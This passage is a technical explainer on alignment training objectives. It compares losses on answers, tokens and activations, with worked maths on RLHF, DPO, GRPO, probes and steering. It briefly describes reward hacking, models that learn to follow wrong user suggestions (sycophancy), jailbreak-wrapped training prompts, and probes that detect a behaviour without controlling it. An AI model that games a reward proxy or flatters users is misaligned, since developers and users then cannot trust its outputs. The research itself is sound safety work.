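# Where the training loss is defined: alignment objectives on outputs, tokens and internal activations

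## How a training loss reaches the inside of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of writing, then train it again to answer questions, refuse dangerous requests and avoid simply agreeing with whatever the user believes. The parts of this second round that aim at good conduct are called alignment training.

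Training uses a number called the loss to measure how badly the model is doing, and the rule for computing it is the objective. Some methods use a reward, where higher is better, but flipping its sign turns it into a loss. Each training step computes the loss on a few examples, works out how much each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) contributed to it, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

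Developers can define the training loss on whole answers, individual tokens or internal activations. An answer-level loss depends on one score, or one total probability, for a whole response. A token-level loss has a separate term for each token, a small piece of the response. An activation-level loss uses the vectors that the network computes while producing text, not the text itself. Because each kind of loss leaves out things that the others measure, two copies of one model trained on the same prompts can turn out quite different depending on which kind is used.

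### From prompt to answer

A program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt "Is the Earth flat?" into, say, five tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token's vector (a list of numbers) in a table that covers the whole vocabulary. Each position in the text then has its own vector, which the layers of the network update in turn. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from it and adds its own result, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

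The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. For five tokens, it therefore computes 5 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, about 655,000, before it begins its answer. Numbers like these, which the network computes afresh for each text, are called activations. The weights change only when somebody trains the model.

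A layer does its work in two steps. Leaving out a rescaling operation, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them for position $i$ and layer $l$ as

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l}).$$

The first step, attention, combines information from the current and earlier positions. This is how the vector at the question mark gets information about "Earth" and "flat". The second step, the feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

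After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Only the logits at the last position decide the next token, because only that position has access to the whole prompt. The software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these single steps, so its logarithm is a sum:

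$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer already written. Answer-level and token-level losses both use this sum.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

In a simplified example, the vocabulary has only two tokens, "No" and "Yes". Before training, the model gives both the same logit, so each has probability 0.5. After training, the logit of "No" is 2.2 higher than that of "Yes", so "No" has probability 0.9 and "Yes" has 0.1.

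Cross-entropy measures how badly the model's probabilities $p$ fit a target distribution $q$:

$$H(q, p) = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k.$$

Usually the target puts all its weight on the token that appears at that position in the training text, so the formula simplifies to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. With "No" as the target, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693 before training and −log 0.9 = 0.105 after. A model that gave "No" a probability of 0.01 would have a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

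Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \log \frac{P_k}{Q_k}.$$

The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 with the trained model first and the original second, and 0.511 with the two swapped. The order matters because the formula averages over the first distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses this to distinguish the main training methods. Cross-entropy on a fixed set of example answers equals the divergence with the examples first, plus a constant, so imitation pushes the model to cover everything in the examples. When the model's own distribution comes first, the penalty is high wherever the model puts probability on text that the other distribution makes unlikely.

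### Back to the weights

Suppose the model still assigns 0.5 to each answer, and the target is "No". Backpropagation carries the correction from the logits backwards through the network. It produces the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change with each weight.

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The error at each logit is the token's probability, minus one if the token is the target. Here that means −0.5 for "No" and +0.5 for "Yes". After training, the errors would be −0.1 and +0.1, which is why the corrections shrink as the model improves. Multiplying these errors by the transpose of the unembedding matrix gives a vector as wide as the residual stream. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, this error vector passes directly back to all the earlier layers, and each layer also sends back its own transformed version. Attention carries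 part of the error to earlier positions, so an error in predicting "No" can lead to corrections in what the network computes at "flat".

When the error arrives at a weight matrix $W$, the gradient for that matrix is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_i x_i^{\top} \delta_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector that went into the matrix at position $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the error that came back to its output. Training subtracts a small multiple of this from $W$. The activations thus appear in the formula for the correction, even though the loss never mentioned them. Katz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that they push to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". In the first matrix of a feed-forward block, the update adds or subtracts copies of the vectors that came in, and in their illustration these stand for the word "team". In the second matrix, the update shifts the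 block's output towards the vector for "Paris".

This route breaks wherever the model samples. A randomly drawn token has no slope, so a score for a finished text cannot send its error back through the draw. Reinforcement learning gets around the gap with the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The training software samples an answer from the model, obtains its reward $R$, and multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by $R$. If the toy model samples "No" and the reward is 1, the correction is the same as the one cross-entropy would make with "No" as the target. A reward of 2 doubles the correction, and a negative reward reverses its direction. The reward doesn't need to be differentiable, so it can come from a person, a program or another network.

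A loss's gradient path is the chain of computations through which it corrects the weights. For both cross-entropy on a given text and a reward for a sampled text, this path enters the model at the logits. For a loss on activations, it enters at those activations, which the model computes before the logits.

### Methods and tools

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers, using a cross-entropy loss at each token. Lambert notes that the formula is the same as in pretraining, except that developers mask out the prompt. The prompt tokens are still part of the model's input, but its predictions of them don't count toward the loss.

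In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) formally treats this reward as a proxy, which training maximises in place of a true reward that nobody can compute. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy without doing what it was meant to measure. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes reward hacking in text as language that the reward model rates highly but that is poor or unnatural.

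The usual guard is a KL penalty. Developers keep a fixed earlier copy of the model, called the reference model, and subtract $\beta$ times the divergence between the two models from the reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies at every token, as $\beta$ times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the token drawn. In the toy example, the penalty before multiplying by $\beta$ is 0.588 for "No" and −1.609 for "Yes", and its average over draws is the 0.368 above. So even an objective that scores whole answers can contain a token-level term. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points to recent models trained without the penalty.

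LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, limits which numbers training may change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original matrix $W_0$ and add a product of two thin ones, so that an input $x$ gives

$$h = W_0 x + BAx.$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the model at first behaves exactly as before. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 8 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the stored result of a training run from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They call LoRA agnostic to the training objective, though people sometimes speak of it as if it were a kind of loss.

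A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as toxicity, from activations. In the simplest case, it is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. According to *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a probe's accuracy across many contexts is evidence that the activations contain the information, but showing that the model uses it requires changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Researchers can do this with a steering vector, which they add to the activations while the model runs to strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

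### The choices behind every objective

An alignment objective settles five matters, whether or not its designer thinks of them separately:

1. What it measures: a score for the answer, the probabilities of tokens, or vectors at certain layers.
2. At which token positions it measures. Supervised fine-tuning counts the answer and masks the prompt, and some activation-level losses do the reverse.
3. Against what target: a written example, the output or activations of an earlier copy of the model, or simply a higher score.
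4. Along which gradient path the correction travels, and where that path stops.
5. Which parameters are free to move.

The table classifies four methods by these choices. The activation matching example is activation consistency training (ACT), from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025). ACT uses pairs of prompts, each with a clean prompt and a wrapped prompt that adds a misleading cue or jailbreak text to the same request. The representation fine-tuning example is from *ReFT* (2024), which trains a small edit to the activations of a frozen model. The probe reward is the one Prasad and colleagues use against false claims.

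| | RLHF | Activation matching | Representation fine-tuning | Probe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Reward model's score, usually less a KL penalty | Squared distance between residual streams | Cross-entropy of tokens | Probe's score, combined with a judge's marks for quality |
| Positions | Score at the end of the answer, penalty at each answer token | The closing prompt tokens that both prompts share | Every answer token | The passage the policy has just written |
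| Target | Higher score, little drift from the reference model | The initial model's activations on the clean prompt | An example answer | Higher score |
| Gradient path | Log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, then back through the layers | From the activations at each layer to the weights before them | From the logits, through frozen layers, to the edit | Log-probabilities of the sampled tokens; none through the probe |
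| Free to move | All weights, or LoRA matrices | Attention weights | The edit alone | The policy's weights |

The labels in the two right-hand columns can mislead. Representation fine-tuning sounds as if it uses an activation-level loss, but only its trainable parameters act at that level, and its loss is ordinary cross-entropy on text. The probe reward does measure activations, but they come from a frozen copy of the original model that processes the policy's text. The policy therefore cannot raise its score by changing its own activations unless it also changes what it writes.

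Training with any loss changes a model's activations, because the gradient passes through them on its way to the weights. The rare exception is a run that trains only the unembedding matrix. It is therefore unhelpful to say that one method trains a model's outputs and another its internals. Activation-level losses are distinct because they penalize differences in activations directly, whereas cross-entropy allows any change in activations that makes the right tokens more probable.

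Irpan and colleagues observed this in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, which they trained not to give in to a user's wrong suggestion. They compared ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which fine-tunes the model to respond to the wrapped prompt with the answer it gave to the clean one. BCT lowered its own cross-entropy loss, but the activations on the two prompts moved further apart. ACT kept the activations close together and hardly lowered the cross-entropy. Both methods made the model less sycophantic. Both also trained only the weights in the attention blocks, so the choice of weights doesn't explain the contrast. Token position may explain part of it, though, because ACT computes its loss on the prompt and BCT on the answer. The comparison changes position at the same time as it switches the loss from activations to outputs, so it can't separate the two effects.

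## What each kind of loss leaves undetermined

BCT lowered its loss while the activations on the two prompts moved apart. Every other kind of loss also leaves something about the model undetermined, because any change to the model that keeps the quantities in the loss formula fixed also keeps the loss fixed. A model with only two internal numbers is enough to show what kinds of change a loss can leave unconstrained.

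### Three losses on one vector

Suppose the model's internal state is the vector h = (1, 1), and the strength of some unwanted behaviour, such as flattering the user, is y = u·h with u = (1, 1). The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so y = 2. A probe measures p·h with p = (1, 0), which gives the first entry of h, 1. Training can change h but not u or p, and the aim is y = 0.

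An output loss for this aim is y². Its gradient with respect to h is 2y times u, which is (4, 4) at the start. With a step size of 0.1, the vector moves to (0.6, 0.6), then to (0.36, 0.36), and towards (0, 0), where the behaviour is gone. But y² is also zero wherever else the two numbers cancel, such as at (1, −1). A model there would behave just as well, yet the probe would still read 1, which would be a false alarm.

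The probe loss (p·h)² constrains the activation h only along the probe direction p and leaves the rest of h undetermined. Suppose p = (1, 0), h starts at (1, 1), and the behaviour is measured by y, the sum of the two numbers in h. The gradient with respect to h starts at (2, 0), so training changes only the first number and ends at h = (0, 1). The probe now reads 0, but y has only fallen from 2 to 1, so half of the behaviour remains. The loss would also be zero at h = (0, 5), where y is 5.

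A matching loss is the squared distance between h and a target vector, here (0, 0). Only the target has zero loss, and y = 0 there. The drawback is that a model with none of the behaviour can have the same loss as the untrained one. The vector (1, −1) produces none of the behaviour, but its matching loss is 2, the same as that of the starting vector (1, 1).

| h | Behaviour y | Probe reading | Output loss y² | Probe loss (p·h)² | Matching loss |
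|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the start | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

How much a probe loss achieves depends on the angle θ between p and u. Gradient descent on (p·h)² removes the part of h that lies along p and leaves the rest alone. Because h starts out parallel to u in this example, the remaining behaviour is

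$$y_{\text{after}} = y_{\text{before}}\,(1 - \cos^2\theta).$$

Here the angle is 45°, so half remains. At 0° nothing would remain, and at 90° training would have no effect. A probe loss therefore works to the extent that the probe's direction aligns with the one the output uses. Full matching doesn't require knowing that direction, but it prevents harmless variation as well as harmful variation.

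Full matching is certain to remove the behaviour only if the loss reaches zero and the later layers keep their weights and get their information only from h. Leftover errors of (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) both give a loss of 0.02, but only the first produces any of the behaviour, and later layers may amplify it. If the later layers also use information from an earlier token position that the loss doesn't cover, so that y = u·h + 1, a perfect match still leaves y = 1.

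### Why gradient descent tends to stop nearby

The output loss led to (0, 0) rather than (1, −1) because every gradient of y² is a multiple of u. Each step moves h along the (1, 1) direction, and the part of h at right angles to it never changes. Training therefore ends at the solution closest to the start, since (0, 0) is 1.41 away from (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 2 away. Which solution it reaches depends on the starting model. Had h started at (2, 0), where y is also 2, the same loss would have led to (1, −1).

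Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, explain why this holds for linear regression with more parameters than data points. All the gradients are combinations of the training inputs, so any part of the parameters at right angles to every input keeps its initial value. Gradient descent therefore converges to the solution closest to its starting point. For nonlinear models, they prove a weaker result that depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of how fast each output changes with each parameter. Its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, must stay between two positive bounds α and β in a region around the start, and the matrix must not change much there. Gradient descent then reaches a solution at most 4β/α times as far from the start as the nearest one. This bound is loose when β is much larger than α. If β is 100 times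 α, it allows 400 times the shortest distance.

A deep network differs from the example in other ways too. Training changes h only through the weights, and one change of weights shifts the activations on every prompt, so a small change in weights can cause a large change in activations. The direction u is also made of weights, so training on an output loss could shrink u to zero without changing h or any probe reading. Cross-entropy against a fixed token keeps falling as the logit of the right token grows, so it has no minimum at any finite logit, and there may be no nearest solution to reach. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, so its updates need not stay within the span of the gradients.

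"Nearest" also depends on how one measures distance. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) finds that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples favours solutions with a small KL divergence from the original model on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from the original model by that measure. But KL divergence compares outputs, and models with similar outputs can be very different internally.

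### Similar outputs, different internals

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study a family of models that includes ordinary language models. They prove that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their vectors span the whole space, their final vectors differ only by an invertible linear map. A probe for one model could then be translated into a probe for the other. But the result requires the probabilities to match exactly. Two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have final vectors that are far from any linear relation.

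Two models can have a small KL divergence between their outputs even when their internal representations are dissimilar. One construction takes a model and shuffles the directions of its token vectors. It then moves the vector for each input so that the most likely token stays the same, and lengthens all the token vectors. The longer they get, the more probability goes to the top token, on which both models agree. The models still disagree about the other tokens, but KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so this disagreement adds little to the total. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives an example with eight labels and two dimensions, where the divergence is 0.002 in one direction and 0.0017 in the other, although the models' unembeddings are dissimilar. A distance between logits constrains the internals better because it doesn't discount unlikely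 tokens.

Such pairs have been proved to exist, and Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, have evidence that training produces them and that the difference matters. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to work out angles between pairs of cities, using examples from within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on combinations of the two. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

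Yang and Park next tried to transfer a good model's ability to two poor ones. Training the poor models to match its token probabilities cut the KL divergence from 0.06 to 0.03 for one and from 0.10 to 0.02 for the other, but their accuracy after fine-tuning stayed around 0.07. Training them to match its activations at the fifth layer, and keeping that loss on during fine-tuning, raised accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. The cities task is artificial, but a similar transfer worked in Pythia-160M, a small real language model, though only with the deep layers. Its accuracy on two-step questions rose from 0.256 to 0.403.

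### Why a good probe can point the wrong way

A probe that detects a behaviour well might seem bound to point along u. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why it need not. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations of examples with and without some property, and let Σ be the covariance within each group. Under standard assumptions the best linear probe is

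$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

The inverse covariance shrinks the directions in which examples vary for unrelated reasons. If Δμ = (1, 1) and the variance is 1 in the first number and 100 in the second, the best probe is (1, 0.01), almost exactly the p of the worked example. The probe correctly discounts the noisy second number, but the output still depends on it.

Sadeghi and Becker compared directions between these two extremes in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They added each direction to the activations, scaled so that all of them disturbed unrelated text equally, and measured the change in behaviour. The best steering direction lay closer to Δμ than the best probe did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 (AUC measures how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect),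 but for truthfulness they steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as Δμ. For sentiment they steered about as well as Δμ, so the mismatch weakens steering more for some concepts than for others.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap when they asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, people and things. A probe told the two apart with an AUC of 1.0 from the fifth layer on, but a direction that detected the invented ones lay about 83° from the direction that made the model refuse to answer. By the formula above, an angle of 83° would leave about 99% of the behaviour in place. For output format, by contrast, a single direction detected unwanted code markers around the answer and removed them in every test.

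However, the angle is not a reliable test of whether a probe will work. When Galeone and colleagues tried it, independently built directions were nearly perpendicular for both steerable and unsteerable behaviours. Many directions can detect the same thing, and two of their detectors were 83° apart. That weakens the evidence in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), where probes for human values had an average absolute cosine of only 0.025 to 0.037 with the directions that steered them. It is also a problem for probe losses, because in the worked example a fresh probe on the second number would still read 1 after training had silenced the original. Δμ is not a safe substitute for u either, since adding it made fabrication worse in the experiment with invented entities.

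In a real model, u also changes with the context. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured which small changes to the residual stream affect the output of four models. In a given context, most of the sensitivity lay in about 23 to 47 effective directions, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the stream's width, and these directions varied between contexts. A fixed probe may therefore match the output's direction on one prompt but not on the next. Shafran and Geva also trained probes restricted to the sensitive directions. These steered 17% to 118% better, depending on the model, and lost only 3% in detection accuracy. This is a promising way to choose p, though they used the probes for steering and not as a training loss.

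### What full matching forbids

If only a few dozen directions matter much in any one context, a loss that matches all 4,096 numbers mostly penalises differences that have little effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state the principle using the Jacobian J from one layer's activations to the logits. A small change v in the activations changes the logits by Jv, so adding any vector that J sends to zero leaves the logits unchanged. In the worked example, (1, −1) is such a vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors in two models and scored the outputs for traits such as politeness. The average standardised difference was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, where less than 0.2 counts as negligible. J may not send the random directions exactly to zero, and trait scores are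 a coarse measure, so the test is better evidence that these directions have little effect than that they have none.

A behavioural loss can be much more sensitive to changes in a steering vector in some directions than in others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measured how sharply such a loss curves as the vector changes, and found that the curvature in the most sensitive direction was between 50 and 3,727 times that in the least sensitive one. Unweighted squared distance treats both directions equally, so the behavioural error can be large when the matching loss is small, and a large matching loss may be harmless.

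*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) measures this in a related setting. It trains sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a model's activations from a few learned directions at a time, on GPT-2 small. For the same loss of performance, autoencoders trained to reproduce the activations needed about 69 directions per token, while those trained to reproduce the model's output probabilities needed about 28. But with the output-trained autoencoders, activations in the later layers strayed much further from the originals, so the model may have reached similar answers by a different computation. Adding a penalty for this divergence largely fixed it, at 37 directions per token. The controlled comparisons discussed later address whether activation matching has the same drawbacks in alignment training.

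### A proxy is a loss together with data

Training can fail to produce what people want even when the loss measures the right quantity. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the alignment problem as a gap between what people want from a model and the proxy that training optimises. The proxy consists of a loss function and a data distribution, and either can cause the gap. A developer who cares about the number of classification errors may train on hinge loss because it is easier to optimise. A cow detector trained on cows in grassy fields may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand, even if its loss function is right.

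In the worked example, minimising (p·h)² is a fault in the loss. The same example can show a fault in the data if training learns a single correction and adds it to h on every prompt. With the correct loss y² and only one training prompt, where h = (1, 1), the learned correction is (−1, −1). A new prompt with h = (2, 2) then ends up at (1, 1), where y is 2 instead of 0.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose using many proxies, each with its own loss ℓ, data distribution D and threshold τ for an acceptable loss. The aim is a model m with a low probability of failing a requirement drawn at random from the whole family T:

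$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell, D, \tau)\sim T}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\ell(m,x) > \tau\,\big].$$

The misalignment gap measures how far success in training carries over to the whole family of requirements. Each requirement's score is the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds its threshold. The gap is the average score over the whole family minus the average over the requirements used in training. Suppose half the requirements limit (p·h)² and half limit y², all with a threshold of zero, and training uses only the probe requirements. At (0, 1) the training average is 0 and the full average is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. A small gap alone doesn't show that a model meets the requirements, since a model that fails them all equally has a gap of zero.

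With Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's simplest method, estimating the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 fresh requirements with ten examples each, plus the same number of examples from the training requirements. A pass-or-fail check needs fewer examples. If a model exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over a tenth of the requirements, it has at most a 5% chance of passing 60 random ones with 35 examples each. Both figures depend on the assumption that the family of requirements represents what people actually want, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build such a family. If every requirement in it limited the same probe reading, a model at (0, 1) would pass them all.

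## Scoring whole answers: RLHF, DPO and outcome rewards

Most alignment training relies on proxies that score a whole answer. A person can say which of two answers is better, and a program can check a final result, but neither judgement shows which words made the difference. RLHF and its two best-known successors, DPO and GRPO, spread that single judgement over every token of the answer.

### RLHF step by step

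RLHF starts with comparisons. The model writes two answers to a prompt $x$, and a person picks the better one, $y_w$, over the worse one, $y_l$. Developers then train a reward model $r$ to give the preferred answer the higher score. The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula that turns a difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

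If the better answer scores 2 and the worse answer scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the better one is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability and loss, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

In the last stage, the policy gradient makes answers that the reward model scores highly more probable. With the KL penalty included, training maximises

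$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The policy with the highest possible value of $J$ has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A smaller $\beta$ makes the best policy favor high-reward answers more strongly. If the reference model assigns two answers the same probability and the reward model scores one of them a point higher, the best policy produces that answer about 2.7 times as often as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta = 0.1$.

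### DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this formula also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The $Z$ term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a loss that trains the policy straight from the comparisons, without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers:

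$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Each logarithm in the brackets is a log-ratio, which measures how much more likely an answer has become since the start of training. At the start both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training raises the better answer's log-ratio to +1 and lowers the worse one's to −1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.2 and the loss is −log σ(0.2), or about 0.60. Very different changes produce the same loss:

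| Change since the start | Log-ratio, better answer | Log-ratio, worse answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| One token in each answer changes by 1 | +1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| Fifty tokens in each answer change by 0.02 | +1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| Both answers become less likely | −1 | −3 | 0.2 | 0.598 |

In the second row, a single token of the preferred answer becomes 2.7 times as likely. In the third, fifty tokens each become 2% more likely. In the last row, the loss improves even though the preferred answer has lost 63% of its probability. That probability has gone to answers outside the comparison, and the loss has no term for them.

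Credit assignment, or working out which part of an answer led to the result, therefore depends on chance and on averaging across many answers. If a person rejects a page of medical advice because one digit in a dose is wrong, DPO lowers the log-probability of every token on the page with the same coefficient, $\beta\,\sigma(-0.2)$ = 0.045 at the margin above. The correct sentences regain probability only because they also appear in preferred answers elsewhere in the data.

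The correction to each token's logit depends on the probability the model gave that token, which is unrelated to the person's judgement. It equals the coefficient times one minus that probability. With a coefficient of 0.045, a token with probability 0.5 gets a correction of 0.0225, and one with probability 0.99 gets 0.00045. A wrong digit that the model was confident of therefore gets one of the smallest corrections in the answer.

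### GRPO

When a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, developers often skip the comparisons and use the check as the reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath*. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and the software compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

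$A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. The loss multiplies it by a ratio for each token:

$$L_{\text{GRPO}} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} \min\!\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated it. The clip removes the incentive to move that ratio more than $\epsilon$ away from 1 in the rewarded direction.

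GRPO sums over tokens $t$, but it scores whole answers because the advantage has no index $t$. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Every token in the two correct answers then has an advantage of +1.73, and every token in the other six has −0.58. A comma in a correct proof gets the same advantage as the decisive step, and so does a mistake that the proof later repairs. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes only the KL term.

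The effects on commas cancel out over many groups because commas are as common in wrong answers as in right ones. Training makes a feature of the text more common if it tends to occur in answers with higher rewards, whether or not it caused those rewards.

### Traits that spread with the reward

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, turn this observation into an exact equation. They give each answer a score $s$ for some trait, such as flattery, and write $\omega$ for the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

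$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s].$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads under natural selection. The second term is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, since a flattering answer stays flattering whichever model wrote it. The covariance therefore equals the change in the trait's frequency. If half the answers flatter the user, and an update multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.8, the covariance is 0.1 and flattery rises from 50% to 60%.

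In a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues gave some answers a trait that had no influence on the reward but correlated with quality. GRPO made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that no answer showed stayed at zero.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 1,600 training questions, the models whose suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation, applied step by step, came close to the measured change. But in these runs, following suggestions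 was itself a shortcut to higher reward, because with four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time gives the correct answer twice as often as guessing.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar ideas from population genetics to training an actual model. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning was a useful predictor of its frequency afterwards, though some behaviours changed dramatically. Adding the behaviour's advantage under the reward function improved the predictions. In one of the report's formulas, the speed of change is proportional to $g f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the frequency and $g$ the advantage. A behaviour found in half of all answers therefore changes about 25 times as fast as one with the same advantage found in 1%. Beam's developers used such predictions to choose filters and reward changes that suppressed unwanted behaviours, including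 needless formatting and answers built on templates.

### Changes inside the model

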